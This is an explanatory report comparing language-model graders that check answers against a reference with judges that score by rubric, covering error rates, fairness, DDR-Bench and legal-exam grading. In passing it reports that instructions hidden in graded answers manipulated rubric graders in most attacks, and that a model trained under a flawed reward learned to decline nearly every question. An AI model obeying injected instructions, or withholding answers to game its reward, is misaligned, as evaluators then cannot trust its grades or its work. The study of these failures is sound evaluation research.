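# LLM-as-a-Checker and LLM-as-a-Judge: grading against ground truth or by rubric, and what each means for fairness

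## What a checker and a judge are given, and what they decide

LLM-as-a-Judge means using a large language model (LLM) to grade text written by another model. Developers use the grades to compare models and, in some training methods, to reward a model for good answers. The term covers two jobs. A checker is given the correct answer and decides only whether the output agrees with it. A judge, in the narrower sense, decides how good the output is, using either a written list of criteria (a rubric) or a general notion of quality. Some researchers consider checking fairer to the models being graded. Whether they are right depends on what each grader is given, what it decides, and what "fair" means.

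### Why language models do the grading

Comparing strings works well when a system must pick option A, B, C or D, but poorly when it can answer in its own words. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of models that predict real-world events, gives an example in which the recorded answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model writes "the FBI" or "F.B.I." An exact comparison rejects both. Looser pattern-matching rules accept some of the right answers that exact comparison rejects, but they also accept some wrong ones. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone also has to write new rules for every task. Longer texts are even harder to grade. BLEU and ROUGE, two older metrics, count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) says they do poorly on stories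 and instructions because they measure little else.

Errors in matching answers to the reference do more damage when the grade is used for training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer factual questions or admit ignorance, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. When a language model compared each answer with the reference, the trained model reached a truthfulness score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 37.2 on a question-answering benchmark called CRAG. When a simple rule made the comparison, the score was −3.6 and 3.6% of responses were wrong, so almost none were right. The model had learned to decline almost every question, presumably because the rule marked so many good answers wrong that answering earned less reward on average than declining. A more careful rule might have done less harm.

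People can recognize when differently worded answers mean the same thing, but they are slow and expensive. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) recruited three graduate students to grade three models' answers to three sets of questions. Because of the effort involved, they used only 100 questions from each set, which still required 2,700 grades. The students also didn't always agree. All three gave the same grade to between 82% and 99% of answers, depending on the model and the question set.

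### The same function with a different context

Any grader of this kind is a function of three things:

grade = G(question, output, context)

Gu and colleagues define LLM-as-a-Judge broadly, as a model applied to an input combined with a context. The context is whatever else the grader receives, such as instructions, examples, a rubric or a correct answer. The result may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. Badshah and Sajjad use a more specific context. Their grader receives the question, the output and a reference, which is the recorded correct answer, and returns True or False.

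A checker is given a reference and decides whether an answer matches it, while a judge decides how good the answer is, with a rubric or not much at all to guide it.

Suppose a system has to say how long the Wright brothers' first powered flight lasted, and the reference is "12 seconds". A checker's prompt could look like this:

> You will see a question, a reference answer and a response. Treat the reference answer as correct, even if you believe otherwise. Do not solve the question yourself. Decide only whether the response gives the same answer as the reference. Extra detail is fine unless it contradicts the reference. Explain in one sentence, then give 1 for a match or 0 for no match.
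>
> **Question:** How long did the Wright brothers' first powered flight last?
> **Reference answer:** 12 seconds
> **Response:** About twelve seconds. Orville Wright was at the controls, and the aircraft covered 120 feet.

And a judge's prompt for the same response:

> Rate the response to the question below from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), based on its accuracy, helpfulness to a curious reader and clarity. Explain your rating in one sentence, then give the number.
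>
> **Question:** How long did the Wright brothers' first powered flight last?
> **Response:** About twelve seconds. Orville Wright was at the controls, and the aircraft covered 120 feet.

A checker that follows its prompt gives 1, although "twelve seconds" and "12 seconds" are different strings. A judge would probably give 4 or 5. If the response said "fifty-nine" instead of "twelve", which is the length in seconds of the brothers' longest flight that day, the checker's grade should fall to 0. Nothing in the judge's prompt marks 59 as an error, so the judge has to assess accuracy from parametric knowledge, meaning what the model picked up in training. If that knowledge includes the right figure, the judge will mark the response down. If it doesn't, a clear and confident sentence may still get a 5. The judge also takes account of qualities that the checker ignores, so the bare response "12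 s" gets full marks from the checker but perhaps a 3 from a judge grading for a curious reader.

Published checker prompts are longer and often stricter. The one that Wei and colleagues print opens with the rule "Take it as granted that the Ground Truth is always correct" (the ground truth is the recorded answer). It also requires numbers to match almost exactly, and if the reference is a set of items, the response must contain exactly those items. A response that contradicts itself scores 0, while a concise and correct summary of the reference scores 1. Chen, Moreira and colleagues (2025) adapted the prompt for *MedBrowseComp*, a test of medical web research, from earlier benchmarks. Their grader first extracts the final answer from the response, or writes "None" if it finds no definite one, and then compares that answer with the reference. The prompt tells it not to attempt the problem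 or argue for any other answer, and to count ambiguity against the response.

One graded case from Wei and colleagues shows how narrow the checker's task is. A model was asked how many times the singer Lizzo had won the Grammy for Album of the Year. It searched its documents, found no mention of a win and concluded that the answer was 0. The reference answer is that she has never won it, though she has been nominated twice. The checker was right under its instructions to give full marks, since "0" and "never" agree. Its task did not include judging whether missing evidence was a sound basis for the answer.

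A grader can be a judge even when its prompt includes a reference. The same researchers also publish a prompt for grading a model's reasoning. It includes the ground truth, and the grade is again 0 or 1, but the grader has to decide whether the reasoning is relevant and precise, so it is judging with the reference as an aid. A grader can also face a purely factual question without a reference. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) includes one prompt for matching a response to the ground truth and another for deciding without it whether the response is correct. This report counts such reference-free grading as judging because the grader has to supply the standard of correctness itself.

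### Names for the same design

The name "LLM-as-a-Checker" is rare. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (February 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues use it for the grader in DDR-Bench, their benchmark for models that explore databases unprompted, and contrast it with LLM-as-a-Judge. Grading against ground truth is itself common and has several other names. Badshah and Sajjad call it a reference-guided verdict, and it is also called "answer matching". In *CompassVerifier*, Liu and colleagues call the task answer verification, and they divide LLM-as-a-Judge into "objective judgment", with ground truth, and "subjective judgment", typically without. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024), a survey, draws a similar line between factuality-based and rubric-based evaluation, but its factuality-based branch covers whether claims are accurate and verifiable, which is broader than matching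 one recorded answer.

Many papers use "LLM-as-a-judge" for both checkers and judges. Wei and colleagues title their checker prompt "LLM-as-a-judge", and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* presents answer matching as the standard application of LLM-as-a-judge in its field. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, instead separates comparing two outputs from grading one output at a time, and puts grading by rubric and grading by answer key in the single-output group. A finding about "LLM judges" may therefore concern checkers, judges or a mixture, and the surest way to find out is to read the prompt.

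### A range of designs

Grading methods range from code that leaves no discretion to asking only for a preference, with checkers and judges in the middle. Any of these methods can grade the flight answer.

| Design | Context | What the grader decides | Applied to the flight answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check | A reference or a test, which code applies without a language model | Whether strings or values agree | Does "12 seconds" appear in it? (No) |
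| Checker | A reference | Whether the output matches or supports it | Does it give the same duration as "12 seconds"? (Yes) |
| Objective rubric | Criteria with a definite yes or no | Which criteria the output meets | Is it shorter than 30 words? (Yes) |
| Subjective rubric | Criteria that call for taste or expertise | How well the output meets them | Would it hold a ten-year-old's interest? |
| Open preference | A second output and no criteria | Which output is better | Is it better than "12 s"? |

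The two roles overlap. A rubric for the flight question might include the item "says that the flight lasted 12 seconds", and a grader that marks whether the response meets that item is doing a checker's work, even if the evaluation is called LLM-as-a-Judge. A checker also has some discretion. If the reference gives a full date and the response gives only the month and year, the checker has to decide whether they match, unless the prompt includes a rule for such cases.

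A checker's results are reported as accuracy, the share of outputs marked correct, while a judge's preferences are reported as a win rate. A win rate ranks systems against each other but doesn't show whether any of their outputs are correct.

### Error rates and the reported score

Every grader makes mistakes, and when it marks each output either correct or incorrect, two rates describe those mistakes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the grader marks correct. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs that it marks correct. A perfect grader has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.

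Let p be the share of a system's outputs that are truly correct, so that 1 − p are truly wrong. The grader passes a share TPR of the correct outputs, which contributes p × TPR to the score. It also passes a share FPR of the wrong ones, which contributes (1 − p) × FPR. No other outputs exist, so on average:

reported score = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a grader with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. With this grader, a system with true accuracy p scores 0.3 + 0.6p, so one that is right half the time scores 60% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. Scores are too high for systems with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above it. A grader that passes every answer gives every system 100%.

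Lee and colleagues count an output as "truly correct" if human graders judge it correct, and they assume that any disagreement among the graders has been settled. Because this standard is separate from the reference, a checker's two rates reflect errors in the reference as well as errors in matching. If the reference is wrong, a checker that matches perfectly will still reject truly correct outputs, which lowers its TPR.

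An evaluator who knows both rates can solve the formula for the true share: p = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, and estimate the rates from a sample of outputs that both people and the language model have graded.

### Three meanings of fair

For comparing systems, the most useful definition of fairness follows from the formula. A grader is fair if its TPR and FPR are the same whichever system produced the output. A poor grader can meet this definition. For example, the grader with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 gives scores of 60% and 66% to two systems with true accuracies of 50% and 60%. The better system is still ahead, but the gap shrinks from ten points to six because a grader with the same error rates for both systems multiplies the gap between them by TPR − FPR, which is 0.6 here.

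If a grader's error rates differ between systems, it can rank the worse system higher. Suppose system A is right 60% of the time, and the grader accepts 90% of its correct answers (the true positive rate, or TPR) and 10% of its wrong ones (the false positive rate, or FPR). System B is right 55% of the time, but the grader is more lenient with it, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20%. A scores 58% and B scores about 61%. One possible cause of such leniency is self-preference, a grader's tendency to overrate outputs from itself or its own model family. Differences in style can also make the rates unequal. If a grader tends to misread long, hedged answers, its TPR will be lower for a system that writes them than for a terse one.

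Fiedler found such differences when two language models graded the answers of two smaller ones, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The measure for each pairing was TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. In biology, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, and the other grader, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.53 and 0.18. Both graders therefore told right from wrong much better for Qwen than for Gemma, though these figures don't show whether they were too harsh or too lenient. The differences in mathematics were smaller and could be due to chance. In one comparison, using a single set of error rates for both systems in the correction formula produced a confident estimate that the better system was the worse one.

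"Fair" can also mean that the standard was fixed in advance, so that nobody could adjust it after seeing which system wrote what. An answer key can meet this condition, and so can a rubric if its writers finish it before they see the outputs. In another sense, a grade is fair if it can be contested. The checker prompts in *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu et al.) require the grader to identify by number the messages that support or contradict the recorded answer, and to copy out the evidence. A developer can then use that passage to argue that the grader misread it or that the record is wrong. A score of 3 out of 5 for tone is harder to contest, although a written explanation helps.

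A grader can be fair in one of these senses and unfair in another. An answer key fixed months in advance might closely match the way one system phrases its answers, so that a strict checker passes that system's correct answers more often than other systems' correct answers. Liu and colleagues attribute "a high degree of objectivity and fairness" to their checker because it matches outputs against objective ground truth and uses no subjective rubric. That is a good reason to think the standard was fixed in advance, but showing that error rates are equal requires measuring them for each system.

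## The case for checking against ground truth

The checker that Liu and colleagues describe as fair addresses their wider complaint about how researchers grade open-ended work. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps, for example to explore a database and report what it finds. Researchers often have a language model score such reports for clarity, relevance or professional formatting, or they look for indirect signs of quality, such as whether the agent's code ran. Liu and colleagues object that neither method shows whether the findings match the data. Their benchmark, DDR-Bench (for "Deep Data Research"), lets the agent look for anything but grades it only on recorded facts.

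### How DDR-Bench works

DDR-Bench uses three databases. The agent can explore one part of each, while the researchers hold back another part for grading.

- **MIMIC** holds the records of 100 patients from a Boston hospital. The agent sees tables of admissions, diagnoses and drugs, and the facts for grading come from the clinicians' written notes.
- **10-K** holds the annual reports of 100 US companies. The agent sees the financial figures, and the facts come from the text of the reports.
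- **GLOBEM** holds activity, sleep and phone data for 91 people. The facts come from surveys of their mental health and social life.

The agent starts with only a name or number to look up, as in "Start analysing the user with userid=2048", and no question to answer. It writes database queries and Python code, reads the results and decides what to look at next, for as many rounds as it chooses. After each round it writes an "insight" of one to three sentences, or "NO INSIGHT" if it learned nothing. When it decides it has finished, it writes a full report. Liu and colleagues grade the round-by-round insights and the final report separately.

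The answer key for MIMIC and 10-K began as factual statements that GPT-5 mini (an OpenAI model) extracted from the written notes and reports. More than fifty domain experts then screened the facts to confirm that an analyst could reasonably infer each one from the data the agent sees. After further checks by people and a language model, the three databases had 2,058 checklist items for 291 patients, companies and users. Some items, such as a patient's sex, need a single lookup. Others, such as the final pathology of a patient's ovarian tissue (adenocarcinoma), require the agent to combine several tables.

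GPT-5 mini is also the checker. It receives the agent's insights, one question and the recorded answer, and gives one of three verdicts: the insights support the answer, contradict it, or don't contain enough information. The agent's accuracy is the share of items where the insights support the answer, so a false finding is scored the same as a missing one.

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether the insights support the recorded fact, however the agent worded them, so they have the checker judge that directly. They rejected having it answer the question from the insights and then compare its answer with the recorded one, partly because open-ended answers are hard to put into a common form. The checker still has some discretion over what counts as support. One 10-K item asks how the profits of the power company AEP changed in 2024 and why. The recorded answer is that they improved, mainly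 because of favorable tax rulings, successful rate cases and higher sales. If an agent reports the rise in profit and the higher sales but misses the tax rulings, the checker has to decide whether that is enough.

Liu and colleagues handle GLOBEM differently, because it contains no free text. They compare each person's survey answers from before and after the study and ask, for example, whether the person's depressive symptoms improved, worsened or stayed about the same. GPT-5 mini answers from the agent's insights without seeing the recorded answer, and a program then grades its response by exact match. Agents scored between 22% and 42% on GLOBEM. Random guessing among the three options would be right about a third of the time, so even the best agents were not far above guessing.

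### The scores and the checker's reliability

In the February 2026 results, Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first with an average accuracy of 47.7% across the three databases, and no other model passed 40%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 38.8%, GLM-4.6 37.5% and GPT-5.2 37.1%, while the weakest model scored 12.3%. Claude's round-by-round insights supported 77% of the 10-K items but only 34% of the MIMIC items. Its final reports supported 61% of the 10-K items, so they left out some of what it had found.

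Low scores might mean that the facts were impossible to infer from the data. Liu and colleagues tested this by turning each item into an explicit question for one of the models, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Its accuracy on 10-K rose to 71%, from 46% for its round-by-round insights and 31% for its final reports. Most of the 10-K facts could therefore be inferred from the data, but the model did not look for all of them unprompted. On MIMIC, the explicit questions raised accuracy only to 27%, from 17% for the insights and 21% for the reports, so the items may have been too hard or the model too weak.

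To test the checker, the researchers graded about a tenth of the data five times. For the round-by-round insights on 10-K, the average score ranged from 31.2% to 34.1%, and in every setting the standard deviation was less than 5% of the mean. They also compared the checker's verdicts on MIMIC and 10-K with those of human annotators, and the macro F1 ranged from 89.9% to 94.0%. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms for each type of verdict, then averages the results so that the most common verdict doesn't dominate.

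Some of the remaining disagreement arose because the checker tended to require specific figures in an insight, although the agents were supposed to describe patterns instead of listing numbers. This would favor an agent that quotes a lot of figures anyway. Liu and colleagues report the human comparison by database, not by agent, so the comparison can't show whether the checker is equally accurate for all agents.

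### The grader need not know the answer

A student who can't answer an exam question is a poor choice to grade it without an answer key. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) applies this analogy to language models and tests whether it holds, using 200 questions. Forty were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark, whose reference answers the team first corrected. The other 160 were new questions on business and finance, with answers written by experts. One is about how a two-year lease on some telephones affects a company's accounts. Six models answered every question, and human annotators marked the 1,200 responses correct or incorrect.

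Five of the six models then graded the responses under three conditions: with no reference, with their own answer to the question as the reference, and with a human-written reference. Every prompt asked only for a verdict on correctness, and those with a reference added that the reference "is always correct". Each model was therefore a judge in the first condition and a checker in the other two, though nobody had verified the reference in the second.

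Krumdick and colleagues measured how well each grader agreed with the annotators using Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a grader agrees with the annotators on 80% of responses and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement. The table gives κ for grading one response at a time, first on all questions and then only on those the grader had answered incorrectly.

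| Grader | All questions: no reference | All: own answer | All: human reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Got wrong: own answer | Got wrong: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
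| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Without a reference, every grader was close to chance on the questions it had got wrong. A human reference raised GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators on these questions from 0.16 to 0.81, a gain far larger than the margin of error of about 0.14 on each figure. Using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference didn't help, unsurprisingly, since that answer was wrong. With a human reference, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the annotators better (0.63) than the much stronger GPT-4o did without one (0.47) or with its own answer (0.52).

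The same thing happened when the graders picked the more correct of two responses. Without a reference, GPT-4o's κ was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on the others. A human reference raised these to 0.92 and 0.83. If a grader can answer most of a benchmark's questions, its average agreement can therefore be high even when its grades on the hardest questions are nearly worthless.

The references helped because they were correct, and who wrote them mattered little. Human-verified answers from GPT-4o worked about as well as human-written references, but slightly wrong references could be worse than none.

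One feature of the design probably flatters the checkers. The annotators worked from the same human-written references, with instructions to grade as if these were correct even if they noticed a mistake. A model and a person who compare a response with the same text will tend to agree, whether or not the text is right. This can't explain the weakness of the graders without a reference, though. Four of the five did much worse on the questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right, and they faced the same annotators' marks on both. (The exception, Yi 1.5 34B, did poorly on both.)

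All five graders date from 2024, and today's models could answer more of these questions, so they would have less need for references on this test. They would still need them for harder questions. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, where harder problems were also harder to judge.

An evaluator could still use a weak judge and correct for its errors with a small sample of human grades, as Lee and colleagues recommend. However, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows mathematically that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 labeled outputs without a judge needs at least 500 with such a judge, however many outputs the judge grades. The limit doesn't apply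 to a judge that is more accurate than the model it grades, but evaluators can't count on having one when they test the newest and strongest models.

### A standard that exists before the outputs

Evaluators can finish either a checklist or a rubric before they see any outputs, but a rubric that asks for a rating from 1 to 5 seldom defines exactly what separates a 3 from a 4. The judge makes that distinction while grading, and may make it differently the next time.

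*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such ratings vary. The study sampled 5,000 prompts from a dataset that pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, and 12 models rated each response ten times. The most consistent models gave their most frequent rating only 70% to 80% of the time. The least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time, and one of these was a model trained specifically as a judge.

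The ratings also bunched near the top. On a scale of 1 to 10, preferred responses often averaged above 8, and two of the larger models gave rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues think this happens because most responses look strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with. Bunching produces ties, which hide differences between systems. On a scale of 1 to 5, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave both responses the same rating in 42.5% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 69%. A ten-point scale reduced the Llama model's ties to 27%.

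Some of this can be fixed without ground truth. The researchers had set the models to choose their words partly at random, but a judge that always picks its most probable rating will give the same rating every time. They also propose averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model puts 60% on a rating of 8 and 40% on a 9, the score is 8.4. This method produces the same score every time and breaks many ties, and it picked the preferred response up to five percentage points more often than ordinary ratings did. Even a judge whose ratings never vary can reward a false answer if it doesn't know the right one, so the judge's lack of knowledge is a stronger argument for checking than variation between runs.

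These figures are also hard to compare with the stability of the DDR-Bench checker. Liu and colleagues report how much an average over many items changed between runs, and individual verdicts can change in opposite directions without changing the average. Girrbach and colleagues count changes in individual ratings, on scales of five or ten values, which leave more room for ratings to differ.

Replacing the judge can change the results as well. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the responses fixed and compared judges on four datasets with recorded verdicts. No judge was best on all four. The largest Qwen3 judge tested was more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs (68% against 46%), but not on PandaLM, a broader set (77% against 78%). Upgrading from one release of another model, MiniMax, to the next never produced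 a statistically significant gain. A developer who switches to a newer judge can't assume that the new scores are more accurate than the old ones, or comparable with them.

Some verdicts depended on which response came first. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order, the smallest Qwen3 judge changed 32% of its verdicts on LLMBar, and MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge, still changed 14.7%. Grading one output at a time avoids this problem, whether a checker or a judge does the grading. Taking a majority vote didn't help much, because a judge tends to repeat its errors. With five votes instead of one, the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% to 48.2%.

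Yang and colleagues didn't test whether a reference would have made their judges more interchangeable, but the results from Krumdick and colleagues suggest that it would. Across their five graders, κ ranged from 0.24 to 0.47 without a reference and from 0.63 to 0.78 with a human one, so the choice of grader still mattered with a reference, but less than without one.

### Verdicts that people can audit

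A DDR-Bench verdict cites an insight as evidence, and that insight links to the agent's query and the raw database result, so anyone who doubts a grade can trace it back to the data.

The researchers used these links to find out why agents failed, which gives developers a diagnosis they can act on. They sampled 206 items that the agents had missed and labeled the cause of each failure using the corresponding runs. In 58% of cases the agent hadn't explored enough. It either overlooked the relevant tables or found them and didn't dig further. In some other cases the agent misread what it found, for example by mistaking a downward trend for an upward one.

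As in the Lizzo case, a correct fact gets full credit however the agent learned it. For example, an agent might remember a company's acquisition from its training data and never find it in the database. The links help people find such cases. Liu and colleagues sampled 1,850 insights from ten models and looked for true statements that the agent couldn't have derived from the data it had seen. The average rate per model ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%, and models with higher rates didn't score better on the benchmark.

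Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two responses was better. When a weak judge debated a strong one, accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But the software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict, and it didn't save the original text. Some of the apparent gain may have come from replacing those default verdicts, and measuring how much would require running the experiment again. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping raw outputs, every intermediate verdict and a record of which outputs the software failed to read. Checkers need the same records, and a person inspecting them can also compare the checker's verdict with the reference.

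### Agreement without shared taste

Two analysts may disagree about whether a report on a patient is insightful, but they should be able to agree on whether it mentions a shrimp allergy. One reason Liu and colleagues give for using "objective checklists rather than subjective rubrics" is to avoid disagreement among human judges. If people can't agree on what makes an output good, a system can lose marks simply because its style doesn't suit the grader.

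People agree less when they have more to match against the reference at once. The three students who graded mostly short answers for Badshah and Sajjad were unanimous at least 82% of the time. In the March 2025 version of *No Free Labels*, three annotators graded longer, multi-step answers with the reference in front of them. They were unanimous only 54% of the time, although at least two of them agreed in 87% of cases.

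The annotators' instructions help explain the difference. Annotators had to mark a response incorrect if any intermediate step disagreed with the reference, forgive small rounding errors, and make "a judgment call" about whether missing information was crucial. They had to decide how much error or omission to accept, though none of this is a matter of taste. Splitting a long answer into single facts, as DDR-Bench does, should leave less room for disagreement, and the macro F1 of around 90% between the checker and people is consistent with that.

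However, the checklist gives no credit for a valuable finding that isn't on it. Liu and colleagues themselves use a judge to decide which of two agents' unlisted insights are more useful.

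## The case for judging by rubric

Liu and colleagues use a judge for unlisted insights because, as they concede, no checklist can list every valid insight in advance. They collect the round-by-round insights that played no part in grading any checklist item, and GPT-5 mini picks the more useful of two agents' leftover sets for the same patient, company or user. The agents' names are hidden, the order is random and ties are allowed. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such contests into a ranking, gives each agent i a strength sᵢ that best fits the results under this rule:

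P(agent i beats agent j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

An agent with twice another's strength should therefore win two comparisons out of three.

On all three databases, the ranking by novel insights was close to the ranking by checklist accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that the checklist doesn't systematically undervalue agents that find insights outside it. However, that conclusion depends on GPT-5 mini's judgment of which insights were useful. It had no answer key for the novel insights, so it could have rated an interesting but false insight above a dull but true one. Similar rankings are also little help to a developer who wants to know whether a particular report is good.

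### What a correct answer leaves out

Reasoning, relevance, tone and safety can matter as much as the final answer. If the reference answer to a medical question is "pneumonia", a response that names pneumonia and then recommends a drug the patient is allergic to still matches the reference. Even a long checklist can fail to penalize irrelevant material. In DDR-Bench, an agent's score doesn't drop when it buries its findings among trivial but true remarks, even though a busy doctor would object to having to read them.

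A language model can reach a largely correct result through faulty reasoning, as one did in an exam for Polish adjudicators. The National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership must write a judgment on a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three language models in the 2025 exam, and the official committee graded their work. Claude 4 Sonnet reached a largely correct ruling, but its reasoning was inconsistent and it cited articles of law that don't exist. The committee gave it 30 points out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. A checker that compared only the ruling with the correct one would probably have accepted the judgment.

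Some questions also have more than one good answer. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, does not grade answers by matching them to a reference, because several replies may be clinically appropriate. Its developers use the original doctor's reply only to draft a rubric. Other physicians then revise the draft over several rounds and remove criteria that fit that one reply too closely.

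A checker's answer key can list both "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation", but listing every acceptable answer is much harder when an early choice changes everything that follows, as often happens in law.

### Why legal questions have several defensible answers

In a German law exam, students read a description of a case and write an opinion that identifies each legal question, sets out the requirements, applies them to the facts and reaches a result. *SoK* (Nagl, October 2026), a review of how people and machines grade such work, explains that students have a protected "answer latitude": examiners may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the student argues it consistently with weighty reasons. They can still give it fewer points than a better-argued one.

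Nagl gives an example in which question A is worth four points and question B six, and the answer to A determines whether B arises. A candidate who defensibly answers no to A never reaches B. Marking this solution out of ten penalizes the candidate for omitting unnecessary work, but marking it out of four and scaling up gives full credit for a shorter answer. If the "no" was wrong, examiners may not penalize the same error again in the steps that depend on it. Comparing the text with one model solution does not settle how to score these cases, so the examiner needs a rule for each path.

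Researchers in language technology usually test a grader by measuring how well it predicts human grades. Nagl argues that a grading method must also apply a stated standard and justify its result. Human grades are themselves an inconsistent benchmark. When 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 German practice exams using a model solution but no point scheme, the highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale of 0 to 18.

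### Eight ways to grade a legal answer

Nagl divides the existing methods into eight "paradigms". The reliability figures in the first row use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and near 0 when their grades have little in common.

| Paradigm | How it works | Evidence in Nagl's review |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured human grading | An expert reads the answer and gives a grade | Experts can recognize a solution nobody foresaw, but a single grader's reliability was only 0.58 and 0.63 in two studies |
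| Human grading with a rubric | An expert awards points for listed criteria | Graders differ less, but the work is slow |
| Closed formats | Candidates answer multiple-choice or similar questions | Grading is cheap and exact, but the questions test a different skill |
| Similarity to a reference | Software measures overlap with a model text | ROUGE scores for legal summaries correlated with experts' scores at only 0.13 to 0.21 |
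| Language model with a reference answer | The model compares the answer with an expert's | The reference helps where the model doesn't know the answer, but it favors one line of reasoning |
| Language model with general criteria | The model applies the same criteria to every task | With no model solution, correlations with human grades were near zero on German criminal-law cases |
| Language model with a rubric for the task | The model applies criteria that an expert wrote for this question | Agreement with experts is often high, but instructions hidden in answers manipulated such graders in 57% of attacks on average |
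| Pairwise comparison | A person or model picks the better of two answers | It recovers the order of quality well, but gives neither reasons nor a grade that stands alone |

The category "language model with a reference answer" includes both checkers and judges that use the reference as an aid. The review's main empirical finding is that a task-specific rubric does the most to bring a language model's grades closer to human ones. On four US law-school finals with 205 student scripts, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. On a set of German exams, a grading scheme improved GPT-5's agreement with human graders more than a model solution did, and providing both worked best. However, the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with human graders.

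Pairwise comparison is the strongest alternative to rubric scoring. In one study, practicing attorneys graded answers that researchers had deliberately produced at three levels of quality. The attorneys' pairwise choices matched the intended order almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.91), while their rubric scores barely matched it (0.15). Nagl replies that the levels differed in every respect, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, which a rubric can record. Students also can't learn from a bare preference what their answers were missing.

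### Seven safeguards for a rubric judge

None of the eight paradigms meets all of Nagl's requirements. The review therefore proposes a "trustworthy rubric judge", which adds seven safeguards to a language model with a rubric for the task:

1. **A rubric that credits arguments.** The examiner writes or reviews it before grading starts. It has separate paths for alternative solutions and rewards reasoning, not bare results.
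2. **Evidence for every credit.** The judge quotes the passage that earns each point, and a program confirms that the passage is in the answer. A person still has to decide whether it deserves the point.
3. **Tests with known outcomes.** An empty answer or a copy of the facts should score near zero. Padding shouldn't raise a score, and a defensible alternative should keep its credit.
4. **Repeated runs.** The evaluator measures how much grades vary between runs, judges and versions of the rubric.
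5. **Calibration against people.** Human graders mark a sample independently, without seeing the judge's grades, and the evaluator compares the judge's agreement with theirs.
6. **A human decision.** The examiner reads every script and settles the grade. The judge flags unforeseen solutions, contradictions and grades near the pass mark.
7. **Records and data protection.** A log keeps the rubric, model version, prompts, quotations and any changes the examiner made. The operator also protects the candidates' personal data.

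Most of these would improve a checker too. The first is specific to rubrics and addresses the objection about multiple solutions most directly, but it is the least tested. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic legal grader on alternative paths or on errors that follow from earlier ones. A rubric can allow credit for an unexpected but sound solution, but we don't know whether language models give that credit when they apply the rubric. For now, Nagl considers the evidence good enough for practice feedback, benchmarks and assisting an examiner, but not for replacing one.

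### How judges compare with human examiners

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on German legal opinions in May 2026. For each of 15 cases, they took three solutions, written by a person without AI, a person with AI and a language model. Three reviewers graded each of the 45 solutions without knowing who wrote it, and the person who wrote the case graded each solution separately. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, received the case, a reference solution and the same rubric as the reviewers. It scored ten aspects of each solution, including whether it identified the issues and applied the law to the facts, out of a total of 100 points.

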